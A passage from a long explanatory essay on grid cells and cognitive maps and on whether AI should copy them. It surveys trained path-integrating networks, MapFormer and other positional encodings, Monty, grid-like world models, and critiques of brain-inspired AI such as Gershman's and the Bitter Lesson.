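This is always greatest at k = 0, which means no repetition. If the field has a height and width of 1, and we subtract a surround with height 0.5 and width 2, the strength becomes 1 − 1 = 0 at k = 0, about 0.61 − 0.14 = 0.47 at k = 1, and about 0.14 at k = 2. The target is now strongest at frequencies near 1, so the network can predict it most efficiently with units that repeat at about that frequency. When activity cannot be negative, the network tends to settle on a combination of three waves 60 degrees apart.

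The programmer therefore sets the grid's spacing by choosing the width of the target. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this in their networks, which almost always developed only one module. When they gave the simulated place cells fields of varying sizes and numbers, as in real animals, the networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared.

Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues wrote a reply, whose main points Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe in their response, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. Sorscher and colleagues took the criticism to be about fine-tuning and argued that their theory already covered the failures. They also said that the grids survived changes in the width of the target, and that bell-shaped targets without a surround could produce grids with suitable settings.

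In their response, Schaeffer and colleagues dispute both of the last two points. The reply covered only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, and grids proved fragile when they varied the width from 8 to 20. The new code that produced grids from bell-shaped targets used a different architecture with heavy dropout. Reducing the dropout made the grids disappear without harming path integration.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Sorscher and colleagues write in the summary of their 2023 paper that outputs with a surround are "essential", which is close to the critics' main finding. But one of their headline claims, that networks trained to path integrate with non-negative activity develop hexagonal grids, leaves out the surround.

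Dorrell and Whittington think the need for fine-tuning doesn't refute the theory, because the brain could have the right settings. This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of the brain, but not of the convergence argument, which depends on grids appearing without anyone choosing settings to produce them.

### Results since the dispute

Later work has produced grids without place-cell targets. Dorrell and Whittington describe a network by Schaeffer and other colleagues that developed several grid modules, as the brain does. It was trained to preserve distance and keep different positions distinct while limiting its activity. Critics of the claim that path integration alone produces grids had therefore found training requirements that do produce them.

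Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, used a more natural task. Their network of 2,048 units received partly hidden sensory information, but never the animal's position. It had to predict what the animal would sense next, much as a language model predicts the next token. It developed 307 units like place cells and 58 like grid cells, in a single module.

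Those 58 units depended on details borrowed from biology. Each unit could excite or inhibit others, but not both, a property of neurons known as Dale's law. Without this restriction, the number of grid units in the part of the network without direct input fell from 58 to 3. In a separate test that kept Dale's law but let units learn their own baseline activity, none qualified. The number also varied widely between training runs, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 19. Wang and colleagues accepted a grid score of 0.3, and only 0.1 in their largest set of tests, while Schaeffer and colleagues had required 0.8. Wang and colleagues' claim that grids are robust therefore depends partly on a lower threshold.

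Grids can also appear without path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports them in an image-processing network that had no memory and navigated by vision alone. In a separate network that did integrate paths, whether grids formed depended strongly on the learning rate and a limit on the size of each update, which are ordinary training settings with no obvious connection to navigation.

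Even when a network develops grid units, it may not use them to path integrate. Dorrell and Whittington cite two studies of standard recurrent networks in which band-like units did most of the path integration, and the networks could track position without their grid units. The grids seemed to form afterwards, because the training target favoured them. This supports Chu and colleagues' view of artificial networks, but evidence from rodents suggests that the brain works differently.

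Dorrell and Whittington are nevertheless optimistic. They consider it well established that networks develop grids when the task combines path integration, accurate coding of position and biological limits on activity. But they acknowledge that the exact requirements remain unclear, and that no such model yet reproduces the hexagons, the aligned modules, their different spacings and the direction-sensitive grid cells together.

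### Convergence cuts both ways

Evidence about whether trained networks develop grid cells gives engineers little reason to build them in by hand. If grids emerge reliably in any network that learns to navigate well, as the optimists believe, then the grid code is probably a good solution, but training will produce it anyway. If the critics are right, thousands of networks have learned to path integrate without grids, so the task does not require them.

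An intermediate position is that grids might emerge only under requirements that engineers would not normally impose, such as Dale's law, but could learn from the brain. However, a requirement that produces grids does not necessarily improve navigation. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the surround in the target, which was very important for producing grids, did not improve path integration.

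A better argument for building in a grid code would be that it needs less training or works over longer distances than a code the network learns itself. Engineers can test this by comparing how the network performs with a grid code and with ordinary coordinates. The result doesn't depend on whether the network's units resemble a rat's cells.

### Spatial codes and thought in general

Grid cells may do more than support navigation. Besides the rats that matched a tone and the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine's family trees, He and Wu cite evidence of a grid-like code for abstract spaces in people, and of periodic activity in the entorhinal cortex of monkeys navigating mentally. If the brain reasons about concepts with the code it uses for places, a general intelligence might benefit from such a code even if it never moves.

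In three-dimensional space, grid cells fire at scattered locations without a regular overall lattice. Dorrell and Whittington say grid cells appear to be made specifically for two dimensions. Most things people think about vary in more than two ways, so grid cells are an uncertain model for thought in general.

He and Wu make the most ambitious claim, that spatial memory is a universal computer. A child who can add short numbers can also add long ones, but ordinary neural networks often fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. He and Wu argue that this happens because the networks rely on quantities like position, which take new values in longer inputs. If a system checks only whether two things are the same, longer inputs produce no new values, because the result is always yes or no.

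Reversing a string shows how this works. The system has a counter, which He and Wu call a clock:

1. As each symbol arrives, the clock moves forward one step and the system stores the symbol together with the clock's reading.
2. When the input ends, the system looks up what it stored the last time the clock had its present reading, and outputs that symbol.
3. The clock moves back one step, and the system repeats the lookup.

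For the string "abc", the clock reaches 3 and the lookups return "c", "b" and "a". The controller, which is the part of the system that makes decisions, never receives the clock reading, so it can follow the same rule for a string of any length.

He and Wu build each clock from rings that, like grid modules, have different periods. Rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps need 28 units in total and distinguish 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 readings. He and Wu identify the rings with grid modules, the detectors of particular readings with place cells, the stored records with the hippocampus and the controller with the prefrontal cortex.

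The proof of universality rests on a comparison with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and its rules depend on the symbol in front of it but not on how far along the tape it is. A clock with a record at each reading works the same way. With the right controller, an unlimited clock and enough time, He and Wu's system can therefore compute anything a computer can. With a finite clock, it can run any program whose tape fits within the clock's range. The proof doesn't show how easily training would find the right controller.

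A separate test of learning used 15 tasks on strings of symbols, with up to 40 symbols in training and up to 500 in testing. The system solved nine tasks, including five that no LSTM (a type of recurrent network) or transformer in the comparison solved, such as binary addition. A version trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error after it was given larger clocks. The system did not solve multiplication, square roots or arithmetic with brackets.

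The comparison was uneven because He and Wu built the memory in advance and trained only the controller, while the transformers had just five small layers and no such memory. Earlier networks with a built-in stack or tape had also handled longer inputs on some of these tasks. The results are good evidence for giving a network a memory it can search without depending on absolute position, but they are not evidence that the memory must resemble grid cells.

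According to a theorem by He and Wu, their system gives exactly the same output within its range with any suitable set of rings in the clock as it would with an unlimited counter. An engineer could therefore replace the grid modules with a single integer that goes up and down. The rings save neurons, which matters in a brain, but a computer needs only 20 bits to count to a million.

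## Building path integration into AI systems

An AI system can add up movements without using a grid code. Researchers have built path integration into transformers, an object-recognition system and a world model, and some also used grid-like codes. Their results help show what path integration and grid-like codes each contribute.

### Rotary positional encoding

Most recent language models mark word order with rotary positional encoding (RoPE), according to *PaTH Attention* (2025), which proposes an alternative. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position.

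Suppose the arrows turn 10 degrees per token. A key at position 4 turns 40 degrees and a query at position 7 turns 70 degrees, a difference of 30 degrees. The difference would be the same at positions 104 and 107. Because the dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them, the match score depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they stand in the text. If both arrows have length 1 and pointed the same way before turning, this pair adds cos 30° ≈ 0.87 to the score. In symbols, the score for a query q and a key k that are n tokens apart is

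qᵀRⁿk,

where R is a fixed rotation.

Different pairs turn at different speeds. The fast ones separate neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones track longer distances. This is similar to grid modules in a corridor, each of which repeats at its own interval. An ordinary language model therefore already has a periodic code for position, but the code advances one step per token, whatever the token is.

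### MapFormer

Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, replaced the fixed step with a learned one. In their design, each token contributes a movement Δ, and the angle at token t is

ω × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ),

where ω is the turning speed of that pair. If every Δ equals 1, this is exactly RoPE.

Take the moves "right, right, left". MapFormer can learn to give "right" a movement of +1 and "left" a movement of −1, so the position is

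+1 + 1 − 1 = +1,

the same as after a single step right. RoPE counts three steps. On a flat map each movement needs two numbers, such as (1, 0) for right and (0, 1) for up. A token that names an object should contribute (0, 0), since seeing a tree does not move anyone.

MapFormer learns which tokens are moves by training to predict the next token. It computes each token's movement by multiplying the token's vector by learned matrices. The transformer version of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine had to be given the actions, and it had to multiply its matrices one step at a time. MapFormer represents movements as rotations in a plane, whose angles can be added, so it can compute all the running sums in parallel.

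The "working memory" version rotates the queries and keys, as RoPE does, and trains almost as fast as RoPE. The "episodic memory" version keeps position in a separate vector and can multiply the match between positions by the match between contents. It is more than a third slower but can store more.

### Navigation and brackets

Rambaud and colleagues tested MapFormer on a grid version of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine's prediction task, which gives the model a sequence of moves and objects. They scored only its predictions for places it had already visited. The objects are random, so the model cannot guess them from general patterns. The harder test used longer sequences on a grid twice as wide, with 80% of the places empty instead of 50%.

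| Model | Sequences like those in training | Longer, sparser sequences |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE, one layer | 46% | 39% |
| RoPE, four layers | 82% | 68% |
| MapFormer, one layer, movements with one number | 66% | 62% |
| MapFormer, one layer, working memory | 100% | 99% |
| MapFormer, one layer, episodic memory | 100% | 100% |

In the ablation in the third row, each movement was only one number, and the model could navigate along a line but not on a flat map, so the gain comes from movements that fit the space. Rambaud and colleagues also found that the trained model assigned opposite movements to opposite moves and movements close to zero to objects. Accuracy became perfect at about the time this separation appeared.

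The same mechanism helped with nested brackets, a non-spatial task. To process a string such as "([])", a model has to know which bracket it may close next. MapFormer learned to treat opening and closing a bracket as opposite moves, with a separate direction for each type of bracket. After training on strings of 32 symbols nested up to four deep, a single layer handled strings four times as long, and others with much deeper nesting. The other transformers needed a second layer even for strings like those in training, and did not handle the longer or more deeply nested ones.

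These tasks are tiny, and their designers chose them because they require a model to track a hidden position. A large language model could also do this by writing down its coordinates after each move, though that would use extra tokens. The tests are good evidence that a running sum of movements lets a small one-layer network do tasks that a four-layer network with RoPE does badly.

### Ordinary text

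The gain on ordinary text was much smaller. Rambaud and colleagues trained 12-layer models on about 100 billion tokens of web text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 19 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. RoPE reached 19.14 and MapFormer 18.79, an improvement of less than 2%. The difference persisted across five training runs, so it is probably real.

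As far as Rambaud and colleagues could tell, MapFormer's gain over RoPE did not come from better grammar. MapFormer scored 79% and RoPE 78% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. Both models were small and undertrained, and the researchers lacked the resources to tune the settings properly. They suggest that computer code might benefit more because it is deeply nested.

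Another limit is that a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A mother's father is a different person from a father's mother, but "mother + father" equals "father + mother". Even navigation has this problem if the moves are "step forward" and "turn left" instead of compass directions, because stepping and then turning leads to a different place from turning and then stepping.

Rambaud and colleagues built a version that can represent order with rotations in more dimensions. On family trees it scored 100%, compared with 72% for the ordinary episodic version and 49% for RoPE, and it still scored 91% on sequences twice as long. But it must combine its rotations one after another, and it ran out of memory at the size of the text model. Because word order matters so much in language, this could be a serious restriction, but nobody has yet measured how serious.

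### Hexagonal encodings for images

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches whose positions are already known, so it doesn't need path integration to find them. Chu and colleagues gave such models a measure of distance that is the same in every direction, which they think grid cells provide in addition to path integration.

The standard form of RoPE for images uses some of its pairs for horizontal position and the rest for vertical position. This makes similarity depend on direction. Suppose there is one wave per axis, and a displacement to the right turns the horizontal wave by 2 radians. The average of the two waves is then

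(cos 2 + cos 0) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.29.

An equally long diagonal displacement turns both waves by 2 ÷ √2 ≈ 1.41 radians, and the average is

(cos 1.41 + cos 1.41) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.16.

With three axes 120 degrees apart, as in a grid cell's firing pattern, a displacement to the right gives 0.22. The difference at this distance is greatest for an upward displacement, which gives 0.23.

Three axes still leave ripples at longer distances, so Chu and colleagues turned the axes by a different angle in each attention head so that together the heads cover all directions. They measured distortion as the variation in similarity across directions divided by the average similarity. It fell from 0.0465 with standard RoPE to 0.0056, a more than eightfold reduction. Both changes were needed for this reduction. Three axes without the turning gave 0.0500, or 0.0287 with a better-matched range of wave speeds, and two axes with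 the turning gave 0.0212.

Recognition changed much less than geometry did:

| Task | Standard RoPE | Three turned axes | Two turned axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 64.77% | 65.14% | 64.41% |
| Fingerprints | 96.16% | 96.58% | 95.43% |
| Palm prints | 77.97% | 82.23% | 81.67% |
| Satellite images | 91.41% | 90.64% | 91.53% |
| Retinal scans | 74.00% | 73.50% | 75.00% |

Chu and colleagues tested two rotary versions of a grid-like encoding on five visual tasks. Each version beat standard RoPE on three tasks and lost on two, so their claim that the encoding "consistently improves recognition across five visual tasks" holds only if one picks the better version for each task. On satellite images and retinal scans, the better version is the one with two axes, which isn't hexagonal.

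Most of the differences are also small. The gain on CIFAR-100 is 37 of the 10,000 test images. The main results come from a single random seed, so chance could easily account for a gain of that size. Chu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds only for satellite images. The gain on palm prints is larger, at four points, but an ordinary learned encoding, which gives each patch its own trainable vector, scored 85.53% on them, higher than either rotary version. The palm images were already aligned with one another, so a patch's absolute position was informative.

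Chu and colleagues also tried adding a distance rule to the learned encoding. In the main table, adding it improved results on three tasks and worsened them on two, although the version with the rule had the best average on satellite images over three random seeds.

Copying the hexagon alone could worsen performance. On satellite images, three axes without the turning scored 70.62%, more than 20 points below standard RoPE. The turning mathematically corrects for ripples caused by the hexagon, and Chu and colleagues did not take it from recordings of grid cells.

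### Monty and the Thousand Brains approach

The neocortex consists of many similar columns of neurons, each of which receives input from a small patch of the skin, the retina or another sensory surface. Jeff Hawkins and colleagues developed the Thousand Brains Theory, in which every column learns complete models of objects. Each column would do this using a reference frame, a coordinate system that neurons similar to grid cells attach to the object. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first AI system based on the theory, and extends reference frames to abstract concepts.

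Monty consists of learning modules that stand in for columns. Each module gets information from one small patch of an object, including its location, the orientation of the surface and its colour. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, describe how a module recognises an object:

1. **It keeps a list of hypotheses.** Each one combines an object, a rotation of that object and a location on it, and has a score for the evidence so far.
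2. **It moves the sensor.** For every hypothesis, it adds the movement to the old location, after allowing for the object's supposed rotation.
3. **It compares.** If the surface matches what the stored model has at the new location, the score rises. If the shape is wrong, the score falls. A wrong colour never lowers the score, because a red mug and a blue mug are both mugs.
4. **It stops** when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others.

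Suppose one hypothesis is that the sensor is on a mug, at (4, 0, 5) in the mug's own coordinates. The sensor moves by (2, 0, 1), so it should now be at (6, 0, 6), where the stored model has part of the handle. Finding a handle there is evidence that the object is a mug rather than a soup can.

Monty can also choose its movements. If the two best hypotheses are a mug and a can, it moves the sensor to the point where its models of the two differ most. Several modules can "vote" by exchanging hypotheses, after correcting for the distance between their sensors. Voting reduces the number of movements needed, with little effect on accuracy. According to *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026), Monty also samples new hypotheses when the evidence for its best one stops growing.

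Leadholm and colleagues trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, each in 14 rotations. It recognised 98.6% of them in familiar rotations and 93.0% in new ones. Accuracy was 88.1% with new rotations and noisy sensors, and 73.1% when the researchers also made every surface the same blue. Monty never trained on noise or changed colours, so these are out-of-distribution tests, and the results support the claim that it relies on shape.

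The comparisons with other systems are harder to interpret because the only baselines are vision transformers. After seeing each object once, Monty recognised about 50% of the objects, while a transformer trained from scratch recognised about 30%. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty but was much worse at judging their rotation.

Training the pretrained transformer took about 528 million times as much computation as training Monty. That figure includes pretraining on more than 21,000 image categories, so the two systems did not learn the same amount.

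When the objects came one at a time, Monty remembered nearly all of them, while the transformer forgot the earlier ones. Monty keeps a separate model of each object, so a new one cannot overwrite the old ones. The test did not replay earlier objects to the transformer, though that is the obvious remedy for forgetting. A comparison with robotics software that also tracks position and builds maps would be more informative. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles particle filters, which robots use to estimate their position by keeping many weighted guesses.

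Monty stores locations as ordinary three-dimensional coordinates rather than in a grid code, and updates them by addition. Leadholm and colleagues say they were not aiming for biological realism at that level. Monty's success shows that a system can use reference frames and movement without grid cells, but that success was with single, rigid objects whose names and rotations the researchers supplied during training. The theory's larger claim, that the same mechanism can handle mathematics or politics, remains untested.

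### Grid-like codes in world models

A world model predicts what an agent will observe after an action. Many compress each image into a code, then use a second network to predict how the code will change. Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long series of actions, so after the agent turns a full circle in place, the model may not predict the scene the agent saw at the start.

In *Vector Quantization in the Brain*, Peng, Dong and Wu (2025) replaced the second network with grid-like codes. Each code is a bump of activity on a torus, as in the attractor models of grid cells, and each action shifts the bump by a fixed amount. The system matches a whole sequence of images against the paths the bump could have taken.

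For example, suppose the positions on a ring run from 0 to 9, the agent has taken two steps of +1, and the encoder places the three images at 3.1, 3.8 and 5.2. The possible paths include (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5) and (4, 5, 6), and the closest to the encoder's estimates is (3, 4, 5). To predict the view after another step, the system shifts the bump to 6 and decodes the image stored for that position. Ten steps of +1 return the bump to exactly the same code.

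In tests on Google Street View, these predictions stayed stable over long series of actions, while those of two conventional world models got worse. The system could also plan a route by repeatedly choosing the action that brought the bump closer to the goal. Letting training adjust the bumps made predictions worse. The score for how much generated images differ from real ones rose from 43.41 with fixed bumps to 47.76 with adjustable ones. Peng and colleagues speculate that the brain, too, may attach experiences to ready-made patterns instead of learning the patterns.

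The comparison favoured Peng and colleagues' system because they specified by hand which shift belongs to which action, whereas the conventional models had to learn what each action does. This built-in knowledge might explain much of the system's advantage.

### How much the biology contributed

In these experiments, built-in structure helped most when the task had the same structure. A running sum of movements helped a lot with navigation and nested brackets but little with ordinary text. This is a good reason to build in such structure for suitable tasks, but it does not show that engineers need to study the brain to find it.

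Engineers had already devised similar encodings without drawing on the brain. In 2024, for example, Olga Golovneva and colleagues introduced contextual position encoding (CoPE), which gives each token a number between 0 and 1, depending on the context, and measures distance by adding these numbers. If full stops get 1 and all other tokens get 0, the distance is the number of sentences. Because the numbers are never negative, CoPE cannot represent a step back.

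PaTH, the alternative to RoPE proposed in *PaTH Attention*, can undo a step. It replaces RoPE's fixed rotation with a matrix that depends on the token,

H = I − βwwᵀ,

where I leaves a vector unchanged, w is a direction and β is a number between 0 and 2. Between two tokens, the model multiplies all the matrices along the way. If w = (1, 0) and β is very close to 2, H turns (3, 1) into approximately (−3, 1), and a second such token turns it back. A model could use this to keep track of whether a switch is on or off.

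*PaTH Attention* derives this design from recurrent networks and from proofs about what transformers can compute. It reports better results than RoPE in language models with 760 million parameters, and it also converts existing RoPE models to PaTH by training them further.

Rambaud and colleagues compared all four encodings. The table gives the scores on sequences longer than those in training. The first task is to copy a sequence while leaving out the blanks. The models had two layers for copying and one for navigation.

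| Encoding | Copying without blanks | Moving along a line | Moving on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 22% | 16% | 39% |
| CoPE | 100% | 47% | 56% |
| PaTH | 100% | 98% | 53% |
| MapFormer | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |

CoPE and PaTH achieved most of what MapFormer did without any reference to cognitive maps. MapFormer's clear advantage was on the grid task. On long texts, CoPE and PaTH may even do better, since Rambaud and colleagues found that MapFormer's perplexity rose more sharply with length than theirs did in published results.

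Neuroscience probably deserves some credit for that advantage, but it contributed more to the choice of problem than to the mechanism. Research on cognitive maps gave Rambaud and colleagues the navigation task and the idea that every move should have an opposite, and led them to connect positional encoding with path integration. But the rotations were already in RoPE, and an engineer who wanted a model to track moves on a flat map would very likely have thought of adding them up in two dimensions.

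The stronger claim, that a grid code is better than ordinary coordinates, remains untested in these systems. A researcher could test it in Peng and colleagues' world model by replacing each bump with a pair of whole numbers that wrap around, while keeping the same images, actions and hand-made shifts. If predictions stayed just as stable, the benefit would come from exact addition rather than the grid-like code.

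## The case against copying biology

Rambaud and colleagues built MapFormer largely with tools that engineers already had, and critics of copying biology think this is typical of AI. They argue from history, brain data, hardware, scale, recent progress and the way researchers explain their results, and each argument has a different weakness.

### The historical record

Gershman examined two famous examples of AI borrowing from biology, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, and found that biology had influenced both, but only loosely.

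Kunihiko Fukushima modelled the neocognitron, a 1980 network for recognising patterns, on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the first practical convolutional network to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so units that share a filter differ only in the part of the image they cover. But the cells in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper differed in more than position. They responded to areas of different shapes, ranging in size from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, and most responded to only one eye.

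This departure from biology made the networks practical. A filter of 5 × 5 pixels has 25 weights, and it fits into an image of 32 × 32 pixels in 28 × 28 = 784 places. In a brain, each place would need its own neuron with its own synapses, so the equivalent of one filter would take

784 × 25 = 19,600

separate weights. A convolutional network stores 25 weights and reuses them everywhere.

The layout taken from the visual cortex was useful, but engineers later found that they could do without most of it. In 2020, Google researchers showed that vision transformers could match the best convolutional networks when trained on enough images.

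Gershman's other example is temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that DQN belongs to. The learner keeps predicting how much reward is still to come, and corrects itself by the error

reward + new prediction − old prediction.

Suppose an animal has learned that a tone predicts one drop of juice. It expects nothing before the tone, so the tone produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal such errors.

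That discovery came too late to inspire the method, which Richard Sutton, Andrew Barto and others worked out in the 1980s. Gershman compares two publications by Sutton and Barto, from 1981 and 1990, on how animals learn to associate events. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used temporal-difference learning. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto would have had the method in 1981. They found it by slowly clarifying the engineering problem.

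This comparison shows that the data were not enough, but they could still have been useful. Sutton and Barto wanted both to explain how animals learn and to build machines that learn, and Gershman accepts that animal studies inspired them in a weak sense.

*The promise of NeuroAI* gives an example in which the idea clearly started in engineering. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, combines a prediction with a noisy measurement. NASA engineers developed it further to track a spacecraft on its way around the Moon. Suppose their calculations put the craft at 10 kilometres along a line, with an error variance of 4, and a sensor puts it at 13, with a variance of 2. The filter gives the sensor a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 2) = ⅔, so the new estimate is

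10 + ⅔ × (13 − 10) = 12.

A navigator can use the same filter to correct path integration with landmarks. In 1995, cognitive scientists found that the filter predicted how people move their arms in the dark, and in 2007 neuroscientists proposed a circuit that could compute it. When the essay appeared, there was still no conclusive evidence that the brain uses such a filter.

Transformers are an even harder case for advocates of brain-inspired AI. Zador told Middlebrooks that they are "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI", because they look very little like anything he expects to find in the brain. *The promise of NeuroAI* suggests that language researchers kept using recurrent networks partly because the brain is recurrent, and that this held them back. But it gives no direct evidence of their motives, and reading words in order is an obvious approach even to someone who knows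 nothing about brains.

The best reply to Gershman is that he sets aside the strongest example, the artificial neural network. He lists it among the standard cases of inspiration but concentrates on more specific contributions. According to Quanta Magazine, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts laid the foundation for such networks in 1943 while trying to explain the human nervous system. Even the sceptical essay in The Transmitter credits neuroscience with the principle that a network stores information in the strengths of its connections. The essay also traces several smaller techniques to the brain, including dropout, which it links to the way synapses sometimes fail. But a resemblance like this doesn't show where an engineer got the idea.

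Neuroscience has given AI one extremely productive general idea, the neural network, and rather few specific mechanisms. This record is a reason to doubt any particular proposal to copy a brain circuit, but another idea as good would easily justify many failed attempts.

### Reading principles off the brain

Most advocates of brain-inspired AI want engineers to copy the brain's principles but not its details. In *Just looking*, Gershman (2021) argues that nobody can find those principles simply by recording from neurons, because people recognise a pattern in data only if they already have a concept for it. He calls the belief that recording is enough the "innocent eye".

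Hubel and Wiesel discovered by accident that some cells respond to edges, when the edge of a glass slide cast a moving shadow on a cat's retina. But they could describe what the cells did only because they knew what an edge was. They later reported that some cells fired less when the edge became longer, which is odd for an edge detector. In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a simple network to predict its visual input, and it developed both kinds of response. They proposed that the cells signal prediction errors, and that a long edge causes smaller errors because each part of it is easy to predict from the rest. They had reached this explanation by thinking about the problem the brain has to solve.

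The same doubt applies to the hippocampus. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky already had the concept of space when they found place cells, and their discovery led many later researchers to look for spatial responses. Hippocampal cells also respond to many nonspatial things, but researchers often set aside the cells they cannot interpret. Gershman concludes that we cannot know whether space is a basic principle of the hippocampus or just the one people notice most easily. An engineer who copies place cells may therefore be copying the researchers' interpretation rather than a basic principle of the hippocampus.

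More data would not necessarily help. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains to a microprocessor, a device that engineers fully understand. The methods revealed some patterns but not how the chip worked, although Gershman notes that other methods might do better. The essay in The Transmitter similarly points out that a complete record of ChatGPT's connections has not given anyone an immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

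But even if researchers need a theory to interpret data, they can still learn from the data that their theory is wrong. Researchers had recorded the cells' strange response to long edges three decades before Rao and Ballard explained it, and it gave theorists a good reason to look beyond edge detection. The resulting theory, predictive coding, is now the basis of Rao and colleagues' proposals for AI. Gershman also accepts that people can learn to see new structure in data, though he thinks earlier theories help them do so.

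Gershman proposes looking for convergence instead. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, that suggests the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. He thinks such evidence is useful when benchmarks can't separate rival methods. For memory, researchers would develop several systems for engineering reasons and, if they did equally well, give some preference to the one most like the hippocampus.

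### Different constraints and the flight analogy

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor goes through billions of cycles. The brain has to run on very little power, and evolution could change it only through a series of animals that all survived. Computers don't have these restrictions, and they can do things that neurons cannot, such as reusing one filter in 784 places or keeping an exact copy of a day's experience. The essay in The Transmitter also mentions gating, which Engram uses and which is much harder for neurons.

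A brain mechanism may solve a problem that a machine does not have. For example, Dorrell and Whittington's explanation of grid cells depends on neurons being few in number and unable to have negative activity.

People often support this argument by saying that engineers succeeded in building aircraft once they stopped imitating birds. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs engineers* points out that this is only half true. Engineers did abandon flapping and used separate engines for thrust. But observing birds gave them many early insights into the shape of wings, and the idea of changing the shape of wings and tails to steer and stabilise the craft. The essay describes these ideas as more fundamental to aircraft than propulsion, which rockets had provided for centuries.

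The history of flight supports copying biology selectively, which both sides of the AI debate can accept, but it gives them little help in deciding what to copy. Engineers could measure lift and thrust separately, so they could keep the wing and replace the flapping. Researchers have no comparable theory of general intelligence that would let them decide whether the sparse codes of the hippocampus are essential, like a wing, or dispensable, like feathers.

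The argument from constraints is also weaker when a machine faces the same constraints as an animal. A battery-powered robot has limited energy, and an assistant that learns about one user has few examples. Gershman agrees that biology can be a useful guide to energy efficiency. When Harvard set up the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, he unsuccessfully suggested that its directors limit their computers to the wattage of a light bulb if they really wanted brain-inspired AI.

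### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the most influential argument against building human knowledge into AI. Sutton sees the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build in what they know, which helps at first, but progress then slows and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes theirs. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

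The argument depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. Suppose its price halves every two years, and a hand-built module lets a system reach the same performance with a tenth of the computation. A competitor without the module can then reach that performance at the same cost after

2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 years.

But if the module still saved 90% of the computation in larger systems, engineers would have good reason to keep it. Sutton claims that such advantages do not last and that built-in knowledge may even hinder later progress.

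Sutton's argument counts more heavily against some brain mechanisms than others. He tells researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", and to build in only general methods that can discover such things. A hand-made grid code builds in a way to represent space, and Monty's reference frames do the same for objects. Replay and a fast memory for events have no built-in knowledge of the world, so they are closer to the general learning methods that Sutton recommends.

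MapFormer's built-in path integration helped a great deal on tiny navigation tasks and very little on ordinary text. That could be because built-in structure helps less as models grow, but the task changed along with the size of the model, so either could explain the difference. A better test would train models of increasing size on the same navigation task, with and without the built-in structure, and check whether the performance gap closes as they grow.

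The essay's examples also show that some built-in structure survives. Sutton says modern vision networks discarded most earlier ideas about how vision works but kept convolution and certain invariances. Researchers also had to invent the transformer before they could scale it up. The Bitter Lesson recommends that engineers prefer methods that improve with more computation, but it doesn't explain where to find them, so the brain remains one place to look.

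Language models only partly fit Sutton's bitter lesson, because they owe much of their success to scale but learn from what people have written. Sutton ends his essay by calling for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than contain what people have already discovered. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised language models for imitating people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. On this point he agrees with researchers who think AI must keep learning after training.

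### Progress without dedicated modules

AI advanced very quickly in 2025 and 2026, and the published designs of leading models include no module that works like the hippocampus or grid cells. This suggests that artificial general intelligence may not need one. The main weakness of this argument is that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their full designs.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, provide better evidence. The nearest thing to a brain-inspired memory in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is Engram, a lookup table that stays fixed after training. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard improvements that modern language models share with Meta's open Llama models: rotary positional encoding, gated units, rescaling each vector to a standard size, and removing some constants that older networks added. Only rotary encoding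 resembles grid cells at all, and it does not track movement.

Open models can therefore write, program and reason without a dedicated hippocampal or grid-cell module. The closed models behind the mathematical proofs of 2026 probably don't have one either, although outsiders cannot check. Anthropic publicly advises using notes, summaries and handoff files for long tasks, and these would be less important if its models had a lasting memory of their own.

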